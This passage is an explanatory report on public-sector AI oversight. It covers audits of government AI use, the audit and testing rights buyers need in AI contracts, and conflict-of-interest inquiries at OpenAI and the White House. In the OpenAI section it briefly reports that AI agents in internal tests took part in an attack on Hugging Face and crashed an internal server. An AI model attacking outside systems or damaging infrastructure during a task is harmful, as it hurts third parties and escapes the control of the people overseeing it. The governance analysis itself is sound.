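Virginia agencies must submit proposed uses of AI for approval through a registry kept by the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA), which provides IT services to 65 state bodies. The legislature's audit commission, JLARC, has been reviewing this system. Virginia Mercury's *Virginia’s artificial intelligence registry faces transparency challenges, study shows* (2025) reports that VITA had approved 90 of about 182 submissions by the end of October 2025, and that agencies were increasingly frustrated with the registry.

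An approval rate of about half could mean that VITA is strict or slow, but it doesn't show whether VITA approved the right half. A year later, in its October 2026 report, the commission found that VITA's approval process had unclear rules and no guidance on assessing risk, as Mirshahi reported in *Virginia IT agency is 'falling short' in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* (2026). The commission wants approval criteria based on risk, so that a tool that helps decide who receives benefits gets more scrutiny than one that summarises meetings. It also wants more expertise in state government, and several lawmakers expect the legislature to act on AI in 2027, according to Dickens in *Report calls for more expertise to regulate AI's use within state government* (2026).

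VITA's rules have a gap that an approval process can easily create. JLARC (2025) noted that an agency did not need approval for an internal system that used no personal data and was still in development. That is reasonable, because staff should be able to experiment. But someone has to remember to submit the system when it leaves development, and the registry will not show whether anyone forgot. The state's contract records would be a good check on what agencies have not submitted. Virginia is not unusual in having a registry, since the commission found that 61% of states had one for AI.

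### What the auditors did not test

The four audits of autumn 2026 detected several kinds of governance failure, and left the behaviour of the systems largely untested.

| Audited body | What the auditors detected | Main evidence | What they did not test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Empty oversight posts, unfinished plans, a council that stopped meeting, doubts about monitoring | Staffing and planning records; a survey about ten projects | Whether the targeting and surveillance tools are accurate |
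| IRS | Missing impact assessments and testing records | Documents for five systems; interviews | Whether the five models select the right returns, and whether their data is correct |
| SBA | A pilot missing from the inventory, no process for labelling high-impact AI, a board that had not met | The inventory and policies; talks with managers | Whether the model wrongly flags honest borrowers |
| Virginia's state IT agency | Unclear rules and no guidance on assessing risk | A review of the registry and its rules | Whether the systems the agency approved are safe |

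An earlier TIGTA audit, in May 2025, came closer to testing results by looking at what happened after the IRS's models selected returns for examination. A high percentage of the examinations ended with no change to the tax owed, according to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes. Accounting Today's *IRS leveraging AI for audits amid layoffs* explains that the models had learned from current tax returns rather than from the results of past examinations. TIGTA wanted the IRS to use those results to monitor and improve the models.

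Auditors can do this kind of audit with only a record of which tax returns the model chose and how each examination turned out, without access to the model's inner workings. Outcomes are an imperfect measure, because selecting a return may have been reasonable even if the examination found nothing and took an honest taxpayer's time and caused worry. A fair comparison would also need results for returns selected by staff or at random. Even so, a reader learns more about the models from the outcomes than from a statement that the paperwork was incomplete.

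Chatbots are easier still to test. An auditor can measure how often one is wrong by asking it several hundred questions with known answers. Wrong answers from the IRS's chatbots could lead taxpayers to file incorrect returns, as Cohn reported in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (2026).

### Audits in other countries

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, has examined individual systems more closely than most of its counterparts. For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), it checked nine algorithms against a framework covering governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls and ethics. Three met all the basic requirements. The other six fell short, exposing the government to risks such as bias, data leaks and unauthorised access.

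The police, for example, used an algorithm to predict where and when crime was likely, and did not check it for bias. The national identity office used an algorithm that a supplier had developed and managed to judge the quality of passport photos. The office could not check for itself whether the algorithm judged photos correctly, and the court warned that this could lead to discrimination. What a public buyer can demand from such a supplier depends on its contract. These findings describe weaknesses in particular systems, so they are more useful to the officials in charge than a list of missing documents. But they mainly concern the checks around each algorithm, not how often it was wrong.

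For its 2024 report *Focus on AI in central government*, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked each organisation directly which AI systems it had. It counted 433 systems at 70 organisations, and only about 5% were in the public register of algorithms. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using. Asking directly may be the simplest way to check a register that agencies fill in voluntarily.

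The Australian National Audit Office, working separately from the American auditors and under different rules, also found that its country's tax agency had put AI models into use faster than it assessed them. Its *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) reported 43 AI models in use, nearly three quarters of them without a completed data ethics assessment. It rated the agency's arrangements "partly effective".

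Sweden's audit office examined decisions rather than documents in *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020), which covered parental benefits, income tax and driving permits. In these areas, computers decided large numbers of cases without a human official, mostly using rule-based software rather than machine learning. The auditors concluded that automation had made the work more efficient and probably more consistent, but that the agencies did too little to check whether the decisions were correct.

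*Auditing machine learning algorithms*, a joint guide by the audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Britain, describes how an auditor can examine a model's data and code and try to reproduce its predictions. This takes data scientists, a copy of the data and often the supplier's cooperation. Few audit offices have all of these for every system they would like to test, which is probably why most AI audits consist of document reviews and interviews.

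### Does missing paperwork predict harm?

A missing test record may mean that nobody ran the test, or that someone ran it and didn't write it down. Only the first case is likely to leave a dangerous fault in place. To show that documentation matters, an auditor would need to compare error rates in well-documented and badly documented systems, which none of the four audits attempted.

Missing records are a poor guide to which AI systems are faulty when nearly every system lacks them. A hypothetical agency has 100 AI systems, ten of which have a serious fault. If nine of the faulty systems and 71 of the sound ones lack test records, an auditor who picks one of these 80 systems has an 11% chance of finding a fault, compared with 10% for a system picked at random from all 100. If the agency improved its record-keeping until only nine sound systems and the same nine faulty ones lacked records,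 the chance would rise to 50%. So the finding that four of five IRS models lacked testing records is better evidence about the IRS's record-keeping than about whether any one of the four is faulty.

A British case suggests that gaps in testing can hide real problems, though one case does not establish a pattern. The Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag possible fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. In 2023 the head of the National Audit Office, reporting on the department's accounts, noted that the department had limited ability to test the model for unfair effects on different groups. The department's own fairness analysis in February 2024 found that the model selected some people for investigation more than others according to their age, disability, marital status and nationality, as the Guardian reported in *Revealed: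 bias found in AI system used to detect UK benefits fraud* (2024). The department said that a human always made the final decision.

The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs found that the department could not identify which clinical records staff had created with AI chat tools. If a chat tool had repeatedly made the same mistake about a drug, nobody could have searched for the affected patients. The department was also piloting a separate AI tool for drafting clinical notes that let staff report errors and managers spot patterns in them, so the safeguard was clearly feasible. The inspector general could establish the problem by showing that the department would not have known if patients were harmed, without proving that any had been.

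Staff losses may be a better warning sign than overdue paperwork. GAO found that one IRS division, among the agency's heaviest users of AI, had lost 63 staff who worked on the technology. The technology chief's AI team lost half its people and stopped or suspended its support for 10 of its 11 projects. A new employee can complete an overdue assessment in a few weeks, but replacing the only people who understood how a model was built takes far longer, and in the meantime no one may notice that the model has begun to fail.

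### Do agencies carry out the recommendations?

Agencies agreed to nearly everything the auditors recommended in autumn 2026. The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give its council a formal charter and to address the staffing shortage. But its AI office had told GAO that it was unlikely to fill the vacancies during its reorganisation. The charter needs only a few pages and a signature, so it will probably come first. The Pentagon had carried out neither recommendation by October 22, though it had had only eight days to do so.

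The Pentagon has a mixed record on older GAO recommendations. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026) reports that two remain open, one on who is responsible for collaboration on AI and one on how the department will identify its AI workforce. GAO has asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on both. GAO had also urged the Pentagon to improve its AI strategy, and accepted that it had done so after the 2023 strategy included the principles of GAO's framework. But the department replaced that strategy in 2026 with one that gives priority to speed.

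The SBA agreed to all six of its inspector general's recommendations, and the inspector general will close each one after seeing evidence that the agency has carried it out, which is sensible given the agency's history. In an earlier advisory, *SBA’s IT Investment Governance Framework*, the inspector general said the agency had known about problems with its control of IT spending for six years without taking meaningful action. One problem was that a governance board did not meet as required, and in 2026 the AI governance board had not met either. A November 2019 recommendation about high-risk lenders was still open at the end of 2024 (SBA OIG, 2025).

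The IRS has moved faster on some points. TIGTA's *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* (November 2024) urged the agency to speed up its AI governance, and the IRS introduced a new policy in February 2026. It says it adopted standard checks on data quality on July 13, 2026, before TIGTA published its report on the five models. Officials often start fixing a problem once they know an auditor is looking at it, so the published response can understate an audit's effect. The IRS also said that as of July, three months after the deadline in memo M-25-21, it had received no guidance from the Treasury on how to apply the memo.

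The IRS promised to finish the impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November 2026, seven months after that deadline. M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that does not meet its minimum practices, although an agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular system. Neither ExecutiveGov nor FedScoop mentions a waiver for the IRS models, and the IRS described them as currently deployed. TIGTA recommended that the IRS complete the missing assessments, but an inspector general cannot switch a model off. OMB, which wrote the rule, could require the IRS to do so, as could the agency's own leaders.

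## What rights does a public buyer need over its AI supplier?

The Dutch identity office could not check its supplier's photo software, and an auditor examining such an office faces the same obstacle. A public auditor can question officials and read their files, but the test results, the logs and the people who built the system are usually at a private company. Some watchdogs, including US inspectors general, can subpoena a company's documents. A subpoena cannot produce records the company never kept, and it does not let the auditor test the system. Whether the auditor can test it usually depends on the contract the agency signed, perhaps years before anyone thought of an audit.

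### A fraud score that nobody can explain

Suppose a benefits agency buys a tool that scores each claim from 0 to 100 for the risk of fraud. The supplier, a small software firm, built it on a larger company's general-purpose language model. The tool flags every claim that scores above 80, and staff withhold payment while they investigate. For five months the tool flags 4% of claims. In June it starts to flag 8%, and people with honest claims complain about delays. An auditor wants to know whether fraud has risen or the tool has changed.

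| Right missing from the contract | Question the auditor cannot answer |
|---|---|
| Documentation and test results | Before the purchase, did anyone measure how often the tool flags honest people, and whether some groups fare worse? |
| The buyer's own tests | How often does the tool flag honest people now? |
| Logs | What information did the tool use to score a particular claim, and which version produced the score? |
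| Notice of model changes | Did the supplier or the model's developer change anything in June? |
| Incident reports | Did the supplier already know about the problem, perhaps from another customer? |
| Audit rights that extend to subcontractors | Is what the developer told the supplier about its model true? |
| Limits on trade-secret claims | Can anyone tell a claimant why the tool gave a wrong score? |
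| The right to stop and leave | Could the agency switch the tool off and still process claims? |

Three sets of terms cover many of these rights. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) tells US agencies what to put in AI contracts. It applies to solicitations issued from September 30, 2025, and to older contracts when an agency renews them, but not to national security systems.

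The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy through, issued its own clause for language models on September 28, 2026. Sellers had criticised its two earlier drafts, from March and June. The clause took effect on October 19 and will remain policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

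The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is an optional template for public bodies. A lighter version covers other AI, but only the high-risk version has detailed audit terms, according to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*.

### Documents and tests

Under the EU clauses, the supplier must hand over test reports dated and signed by the responsible staff, along with accuracy figures for particular groups of people. If the supplier in the example tested its tool only on claims written in one language, the auditor could see that in the file. M-25-22 directs agencies to obtain enough information from suppliers to complete the impact assessments required by its companion memo, M-25-21.

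Sellers objected to a similar duty in GSA's June draft. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argues that a firm building on someone else's model cannot hand over training details and internal tests that the developer does not share. This is a fair objection about the developer's tests, but the firm can test its own tool, and the Coalition accepts that a contractor can document its own set-up and sample its own outputs. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a separate OMB memo of December 2025 on ideological bias requires sellers to tell agencies how a language model's makers built, trained and modified it. That memo exempts open-source models.

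M-25-22's strongest provisions cover the buyer's own tests. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter, and the supplier must provide the necessary access and time. The agency must use its own test data, which should resemble real cases and stay hidden from the supplier.

The amount of access matters too, because an auditor allowed only a few test claims could be unable to tell whether the tool has changed. Suppose the tool flagged 4% of honest claims when the agency bought it and now flags 8%. If the auditor runs 1,000 old claims that investigators have already cleared, the tool should flag about 80 instead of 40, a difference far too large to be chance. If the contract allowed only 50 claims, the tool should flag about four instead of two, but a tool that had not changed would flag four or more about one time in seven.

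The final GSA clause also reserves the government's right to run automated assessments of a model. ACT (2026), which represents app developers, had complained that a company might lose a contract arbitrarily because the June draft did not require the government to disclose its test methods. Like any auditor, an agency needs to keep its test questions secret beforehand. Afterwards, it could show the supplier the cases the model got wrong and use new ones next time.

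### Logs, changes and incidents

According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, when a language model works through several steps, the GSA clause requires the system to summarize the steps it records, including through an audit trail for administrators. In the example, the trail might show that the tool looked up a claimant's previous addresses before scoring the claim. The summary does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required more, including a record of which model handled a request and why. That record would have shown the auditor whether claims began going to a different model in June.

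Under the GSA clause, the supplier must delete government data when the contract ends, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. This protects claimants' privacy, but an auditor who arrives a year later may have no data to examine. The agency may not own the logs either, because the final clause left logs and metadata out of the "data outputs" that belong to the government, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The EU clauses deal with this better because the supplier keeps the logs under its control for the length of the contract and hands them over at the end.

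Notice of changes is harder to secure because the supplier may not know a change has happened. The June draft required 30 days' notice of a planned material change, and notice within seven days of discovering that a change had made the model worse. The Coalition replied that a firm using another company's model often learns of a change only if the developer publishes release notes. The final clause still covers change notices, but Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that a supplier may depend on the model's provider for the information. The EU clauses require a new conformity assessment when the supplier substantially modifies the system, but leave unclear what happens when the developer makes the change.

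An agency with the right to run tests can partly protect itself against unannounced changes by repeating a fixed set of questions, as an auditor can with a frontier model. If the average score for the same 200 old claims jumped in June, the agency would know the tool had changed even without a notice. M-25-22 also encourages agencies to require suppliers to go back to the previous version if a new one performs worse, but that works only while the developer still offers the old model.

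Incident reporting is the weakest part of the American rules. The GSA clause gives suppliers 72 hours to report a security incident that may affect government data, and 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause once they know of it. Wrongly delaying thousands of payments probably doesn't count as a security incident. M-25-22 does not list incident reports among its contract terms. So a supplier could learn from another customer that its tool misreads foreign names and have no clear duty to tell the agency.

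Under the EU clauses, a supplier that has reason to think its system breaches the agreed terms must correct it immediately and inform the buyer. The Coalition asked GSA to define AI incidents separately from cybersecurity incidents so that sellers would not have to file duplicate reports. A good definition would also help auditors. An agency could write its own definition, such as any error that affects more than 50 claimants.

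### The company behind the supplier

How much access an auditor needs beyond the supplier depends on how the supplier runs the model. If the fraud tool sends each claim to the developer over the internet, the developer handles claimants' data and can change the model at any time. If the supplier runs a downloaded copy on its own servers, the developer never sees the data, and the model stays the same until the supplier replaces it.

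The June draft tied duties to each company's role, such as developing or hosting the model. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called these terms unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. A supplier that downloads a model may have no negotiated contract with its developer in which to include the terms. According to FedScoop, the final clause requires suppliers to pass its terms on only to subcontractors that handle government data. The supplier remains responsible even if it does not control the model. To show that it has vetted its subcontractors, it may rely on their written assurances and existing audit or certification papers.

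A written assurance alone does not let an auditor check whether it is true. The EU clauses require more of the supplier itself, which must give the buyer's auditor information, staff interviews and access to its premises. The buyer can have an audit done once a year or after a substantial modification, and may publish the conclusions. The buyer pays the auditor, so the supplier has no control over the fee. The buyer also reimburses the supplier's reasonable costs, unless the audit finds a breach.

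The EU audit clause does not mention the supplier's own suppliers, and M-25-22 gives no right to audit subcontractors. The nearest substitute is the EU documentation rules, which require the supplier to describe its licences and contracts for third-party components. From these descriptions, the auditor could at least see whether the developer had promised to give notice of changes.

A small software firm is unlikely to get audit rights from a large AI developer. The Coalition says that the major providers sell on standard, non-negotiable terms. It suggested that GSA negotiate with the developers itself and publish a list of accepted models for contractors to use. This seems the most practical idea in the dispute, because the federal government has bargaining power that its contractors lack. GSA could ask the developers to give auditors access in the same negotiation.

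### Trade secrets and the Houston teachers

The school district in Houston, Texas, used SAS software to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test scores, and relied on the estimates when deciding whom to dismiss. SAS treated its formulas and code as trade secrets, and the district did not check the estimates itself. The district also told teachers that it would not correct an individual estimate, because it would have to rerun the analysis for everyone, which would be costly and might change other teachers' results.

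The teachers' union sued. In May 2017, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, a federal judge let its due process claim go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were right. He did not order SAS to reveal its formulas, reasoning that if their secrecy made fair dismissals impossible, the district should drop the policy. The case settled that October, before trial, and the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not independently verify them.

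The district lost its ability to defend its own decisions when it accepted SAS's secrecy. A benefits agency could have the same problem if it cannot explain a fraud score to a claimant or a judge. It can avoid this without publishing the supplier's code by having an auditor bound by confidentiality test the tool and read the logs, and by giving the claimant the facts behind the score and a chance to correct them.

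The rules differ on how much a supplier may keep secret. GSA's June draft excused contractors from disclosing source code, model weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). M-25-22 bars contracts that stop an agency from sharing the supplier's test results internally, but that may not help a claimant's lawyer. An EU clause requires the most disclosure. The supplier must provide what the agency needs to explain a decision, up to and including source code, and the agency may pass it to the people affected as far as necessary. That clause would have given Houston's teachers what they needed, but a public body has to choose to include it.

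### Stopping and leaving

The final GSA clause lets the government suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had dealt with the performance problems. If the government ends a contract because of the supplier's failures, the supplier's liability for the cost of removing the model is capped at 25% of the value of the affected order, according to FedScoop.

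The right to suspend an AI tool is of little use to an agency that cannot process claims without it. M-25-22 therefore requires contract terms that protect against "vendor lock-in", where changing suppliers is too expensive. These terms can require the supplier to share knowledge with the agency, give the agency rights to code written under the contract, and provide data in a form that other systems can read. The benefits agency would need its claims, the tool's scores and the investigators' findings. It could then test a rival product on the same cases, or go back to having staff choose which claims to investigate.

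### What states put in their contracts

State and local governments buy many of the systems that affect people most directly, and M-25-22 does not bind them. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed thousands of state AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Boilerplate made up 77% of the provisions, while only 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. Some contracts run for a decade or more.

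These percentages count provisions, so they do not show how many contracts lack an audit right. A long contract might contain one excellent clause on testing among 100 others. The researchers found that agencies may not ask about bias testing or how a model reaches its decisions. They propose standard clauses, closer review of riskier purchases (already done in San José and Colorado) and a fact sheet from the supplier before each award or renewal.

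Many states also share contracts. One state runs the competition and negotiates the terms, and others buy on the same terms without repeating the work. Including or omitting a good audit clause in a shared contract would therefore quickly affect every state that uses it.

### Audits as a condition of purchase

Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require audits of frontier developers before buying their models, with the strictest requirements in high-stakes fields such as health and defence. A benefits agency might accept only tools built on a model whose developer had passed a Level 1 audit in the past year. A small software firm selling to the agency would then have to choose an audited model, and developers that wanted government customers would have to commission audits.

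The proposal needs no new statute if agencies already have the power to set purchase conditions. One audit could serve every customer, which matters because audits are expensive relative to a typical purchase. The median state AI contract in a 2023 collection was worth about $1 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so a Level 1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000 would cost 30% to 60% as much as the contract.

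A developer that sells little to governments could ignore the requirement. An agency that badly wanted a particular model might waive it, especially if few models qualified. The agency would also still need to test whether the fraud tool treats claimants fairly. Much of that depends on the supplier's instructions and data, so an audit of the developer would reveal almost nothing about it.

### Fewer bidders, higher costs and unused rights

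Sellers argue that strict terms will keep the government from getting good products. The Coalition warns of a "chilling effect" on contractors' use of AI, and BSA, a software trade group, said that companies delivering finished products built on language models would probably be unable to comply with the June draft. A firm that is held responsible for a model it does not control has to charge more to cover the risk or decline to bid. Small firms are least able to absorb that risk, so strict terms could leave agencies with a few large suppliers and make lock-in worse.

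These warnings are predictions from organisations whose members would bear the costs. GSA could test them by comparing bidder numbers and prices before and after October 19. It has already accepted part of the argument, since the final clause applies only when a language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying.

The harder objection is that many agencies lack the staff to use these rights. For each quarterly test, someone has to assemble settled cases, run them through the system and interpret the results. Even the IRS has lost many of its AI staff, and a small county benefits office may have no data specialist. Such an office would pay a higher price for audit terms it could not use.

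A central team could test a widely used product for all the agencies that buy it, as long as each contract lets the agency transfer its testing right to another public body. If an office can insist on only a few rights, it should probably start with the rights to test the product, see its logs and stop using it. With those, a visiting auditor could find out that the fraud tool had changed in June, and the agency could switch it off while the supplier worked out why.

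## What do conflict-of-interest inquiries reveal about AI companies and public buyers?

A benefits agency with good contract rights can find out what its fraud tool does, but it may still not know why an official picked that supplier. A conflict-of-interest inquiry examines the people behind a decision and what they stood to gain from it. In 2025 and 2026, members of Congress and state attorneys general asked about private interests at OpenAI, the White House and the Pentagon. The interests were often real and disclosure was patchy, but the inquiries have not established that the interests or the gaps in disclosure led to an unsafe decision about AI.

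### How an investigator matches interests to decisions

In the invented case of a health official who owns shares in an AI supplier and steers a hospital contract to it, the investigator starts by listing the official's interests. A spouse's holdings, a stake in an investment fund or talks about a future job can matter as much as the shares. The investigator checks the official's disclosure forms against company registers, fund documents and court records.

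The investigator then lists the decisions the official took part in and looks for matches. An official can influence a contract without signing it, for instance by writing the requirements or choosing who scores the bids.

For each match, the investigator checks whether the official disclosed the interest, stayed out of the decision (recusal) or held a waiver, which is formal permission to take part anyway. Dates matter because a recusal in June comes too late if the official drafted the requirements in March.

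Finally, the investigator asks whether the decision departed from normal procedure. Suppose the hospital normally tests an AI product on old patient records before buying it, but skipped the test for four of its 40 purchases. If the purchase from the official's company was one of the four, that looks bad. But a purchase picked at random would have a 10% chance of being one of them, so the investigator still has to find out who ordered the exception and why.

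### The criminal rule for US officials

Section 208 of the US federal criminal code bars executive branch officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular government matter if they know they have a financial interest in it. The ban also applies if the interest belongs to a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, an outside employer or a company with which the official is discussing a job. Giving advice counts as taking part. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the breach was wilful.

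Prosecutors do not have to prove that the decision was bad or that the official made any money. This makes the rule easier to enforce, because no one has to establish the official's motives. A conviction would therefore not show whether an AI system was unsafe.

An official can get a conflict-of-interest waiver by fully disclosing the interest, in advance, to whoever made the appointment. That person must state in writing that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of the official's work. The people who want to hire an expert therefore also decide whether the expert's investments matter. There is a reasonable case for allowing waivers, since people who understand an industry often have investments in it.

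Section 208 does not cover the president, the vice-president, members of Congress or company executives. At a company, the main checks on conflicts of interest are directors' legal duties, the company's own conflict policy and, if it is listed, securities law.

### The review of OpenAI's board crisis

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023, but he returned within days. In December, a special committee of the board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, according to OpenAI's summary.

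WilmerHale concluded that trust had broken down between the old board and both Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It found that the old board had acted in good faith but had not realised that firing Altman would destabilise the company. The board had also given him no chance to respond to its concerns (Gerut, 2024, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*). Bret Taylor, the new chair, said those concerns did not involve product safety or security, the company's finances or its statements to customers.

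Taylor's statement answers the safety question directly, but outsiders cannot check it. OODA Loop (2024) reported that the lawyers had submitted a report, which OpenAI did not publish. According to Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 New Yorker article, the investigation never produced a written report. If so, a later investigator could not follow the lawyers' reasoning and would have to start again from the documents. OpenAI also chose and paid the lawyers, so the review had the same weakness as an audit whose client picks the auditor.

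### Altman's outside investments

On May 8, 2026, James Comer, the Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman about possible conflicts between his own holdings and OpenAI's deals. The letter (House Oversight Committee, 2026) relies on press reports. According to one, Altman had put $375 million into Helion, a nuclear fusion company, in 2021 and later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in it. OpenAI's investment would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its earlier value, and raised the paper value of Altman's existing stake about sixfold.

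Comer also cited a report that the old board knew too little about Altman's investments to tell whether they posed conflicts. This does not necessarily contradict WilmerHale, because a board might well lose trust in a chief executive who had not told it what he owned. The new board created an audit committee to review such conflicts but never disclosed the findings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* (2026). Comer asked for that committee's records, OpenAI's conflict policies since 2015 and a briefing by May 22.

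Six Republican state attorneys general separately asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public, accusing him of "a history of self-dealing". Taylor testified that month in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had been "forthright" about his other companies. Altman had also recused himself from recent discussions of a Helion deal, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman's Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI's IPO*. An investigator could compare the date of his recusal with the date of his proposal, since recusing himself would not undo any influence he had already had on the price.

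Comer's letter and the attorneys general's request contain allegations, not findings. Comer had supported Musk's cost-cutting work in government, and Musk was seeking Altman's removal through the lawsuit, which he later lost (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*). Comer's possible political motive does not make his allegations false, but it is a good reason to check the records before believing them.

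A bad deal with Helion would waste OpenAI's money without making its models more dangerous. The attorneys general raised one point that does bear on safety when they complained that Altman holds no direct stake in OpenAI and that his financial interests therefore have little to do with its performance. If so, he has less to gain personally from rushing out a model, though his other companies could still profit if OpenAI grows quickly and buys from them.

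### Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The larger conflict at OpenAI is structural, because a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a business whose investors expect a return. OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, the company kept the nonprofit in control and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission.

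In October 2025, both officials agreed not to object, on conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the corporation's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. Section 208 keeps a conflicted official out of the decision, whereas the memorandum lets OpenAI's directors take part. The memorandum's rule is harder to enforce, because a director who wants an early release for commercial reasons can usually think of a safety argument for it.

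The Safety and Security Committee is therefore the more practical protection. It is part of the nonprofit's board, and its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the corporation's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The committee reviews safety in how models are developed and deployed. A contract gives it an effective right of approval over the corporation's safety actions, and it can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

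Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had used these powers. He said it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He reported no resistance from the company. This testimony weakens a critic's view, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) when the states approved the deal, that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. But Kolter gave few details, so it is unclear which models the committee delayed and why.

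Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring, reviewed each condition in September 2026. It found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff to oversee the business. The contract that gives the committee its approval right is not public. The nonprofit had until late October 2026 to appoint at least one more director who does not sit on the corporation's board, and had not yet done so. The two directors who joined that summer sit on both boards and run companies that are OpenAI customers.

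A customer on the board might push for a safer product or for a faster release. Most of the corporation's directors must be independent, but the board decides who qualifies, and OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict policy. A majority could meet the board's test for independence and still have business reasons to want the next model released soon.

The most important gap is in what the committee is told. The attack on Hugging Face happened during internal testing, before there was a release for the committee to halt. According to the campaign's account, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 and advised that stopping them "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company resumed the tests on July 7. The committee's remit covers development, so it could have asked for a pause if somebody had told it. It is not publicly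 known whether anyone did. OpenAI has said that the committee oversees its investigation of the attack.

The two states relied on different evidence. Delaware spent a year on its review and hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California stated that it relied solely on information that OpenAI said was accurate. Neither state found that money had distorted an earlier safety decision, since their conditions were meant to prevent such distortion. California can monitor how the conditions work, because OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. California's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack names the foundation as well as the company, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity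 failures* (2026).

### The waivers for David Sacks

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee, a status for temporary staff who work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. This allowed him to keep working for his investment firm, Craft Ventures, while advising the president.

Sacks and his firm, Craft, sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, according to *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025). Sacks also gave up holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI. But he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI (Michigan Public, 2025).

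The White House dealt with the rest through two waivers. The first, dated March 5, 2025, allowed Sacks to work on "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", as quoted by The Lever. Such matters affect a whole class of companies, as a rule for all crypto exchanges would, so this language would not cover a contract with one named company. The second waiver covered his AI holdings and followed in mid-2025, according to *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*.

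An official with a valid waiver can legally take part within its limits. An investigator can still ask whether the White House had good grounds for the waiver and whether Sacks stayed within it. According to a letter to the Office of Government Ethics on the Senate Banking Committee's website, outsiders cannot judge the grounds for the waiver because Sacks's financial disclosure report is not public. Kathleen Clark, a scholar of government ethics, told Michigan Public that these were "sham ethics waivers" without rigorous analysis. The White House counsel who signed the first waiver evidently judged that it met the legal test, and Sacks has rejected accusations that he used the post for his own benefit.

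In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren and seven other members of Congress asked whether Sacks had worked more than the 130 days he was allowed (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). The limit matters, the members wrote, because Craft could keep paying him only because his status was temporary. They did not establish that he had passed the limit. Calendars, building entry logs and emails would probably settle the count.

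The Sacks case bears more directly on AI safety than Altman's fusion shares do, because a White House adviser on AI can influence safety rules for the whole industry. So far the dispute has been about what Sacks owned and how long he worked. To connect it with safety, an investigator would need to choose a decision, such as whether to require tests before a model's release, and find out what Sacks advised and which of his holdings stood to gain.

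### Why did the Pentagon buy Grok?

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, Elon Musk's xAI and others. xAI received a $200 million contract for its chatbot, Grok. MeriTalk noted that Musk had helped lead the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team, until May.

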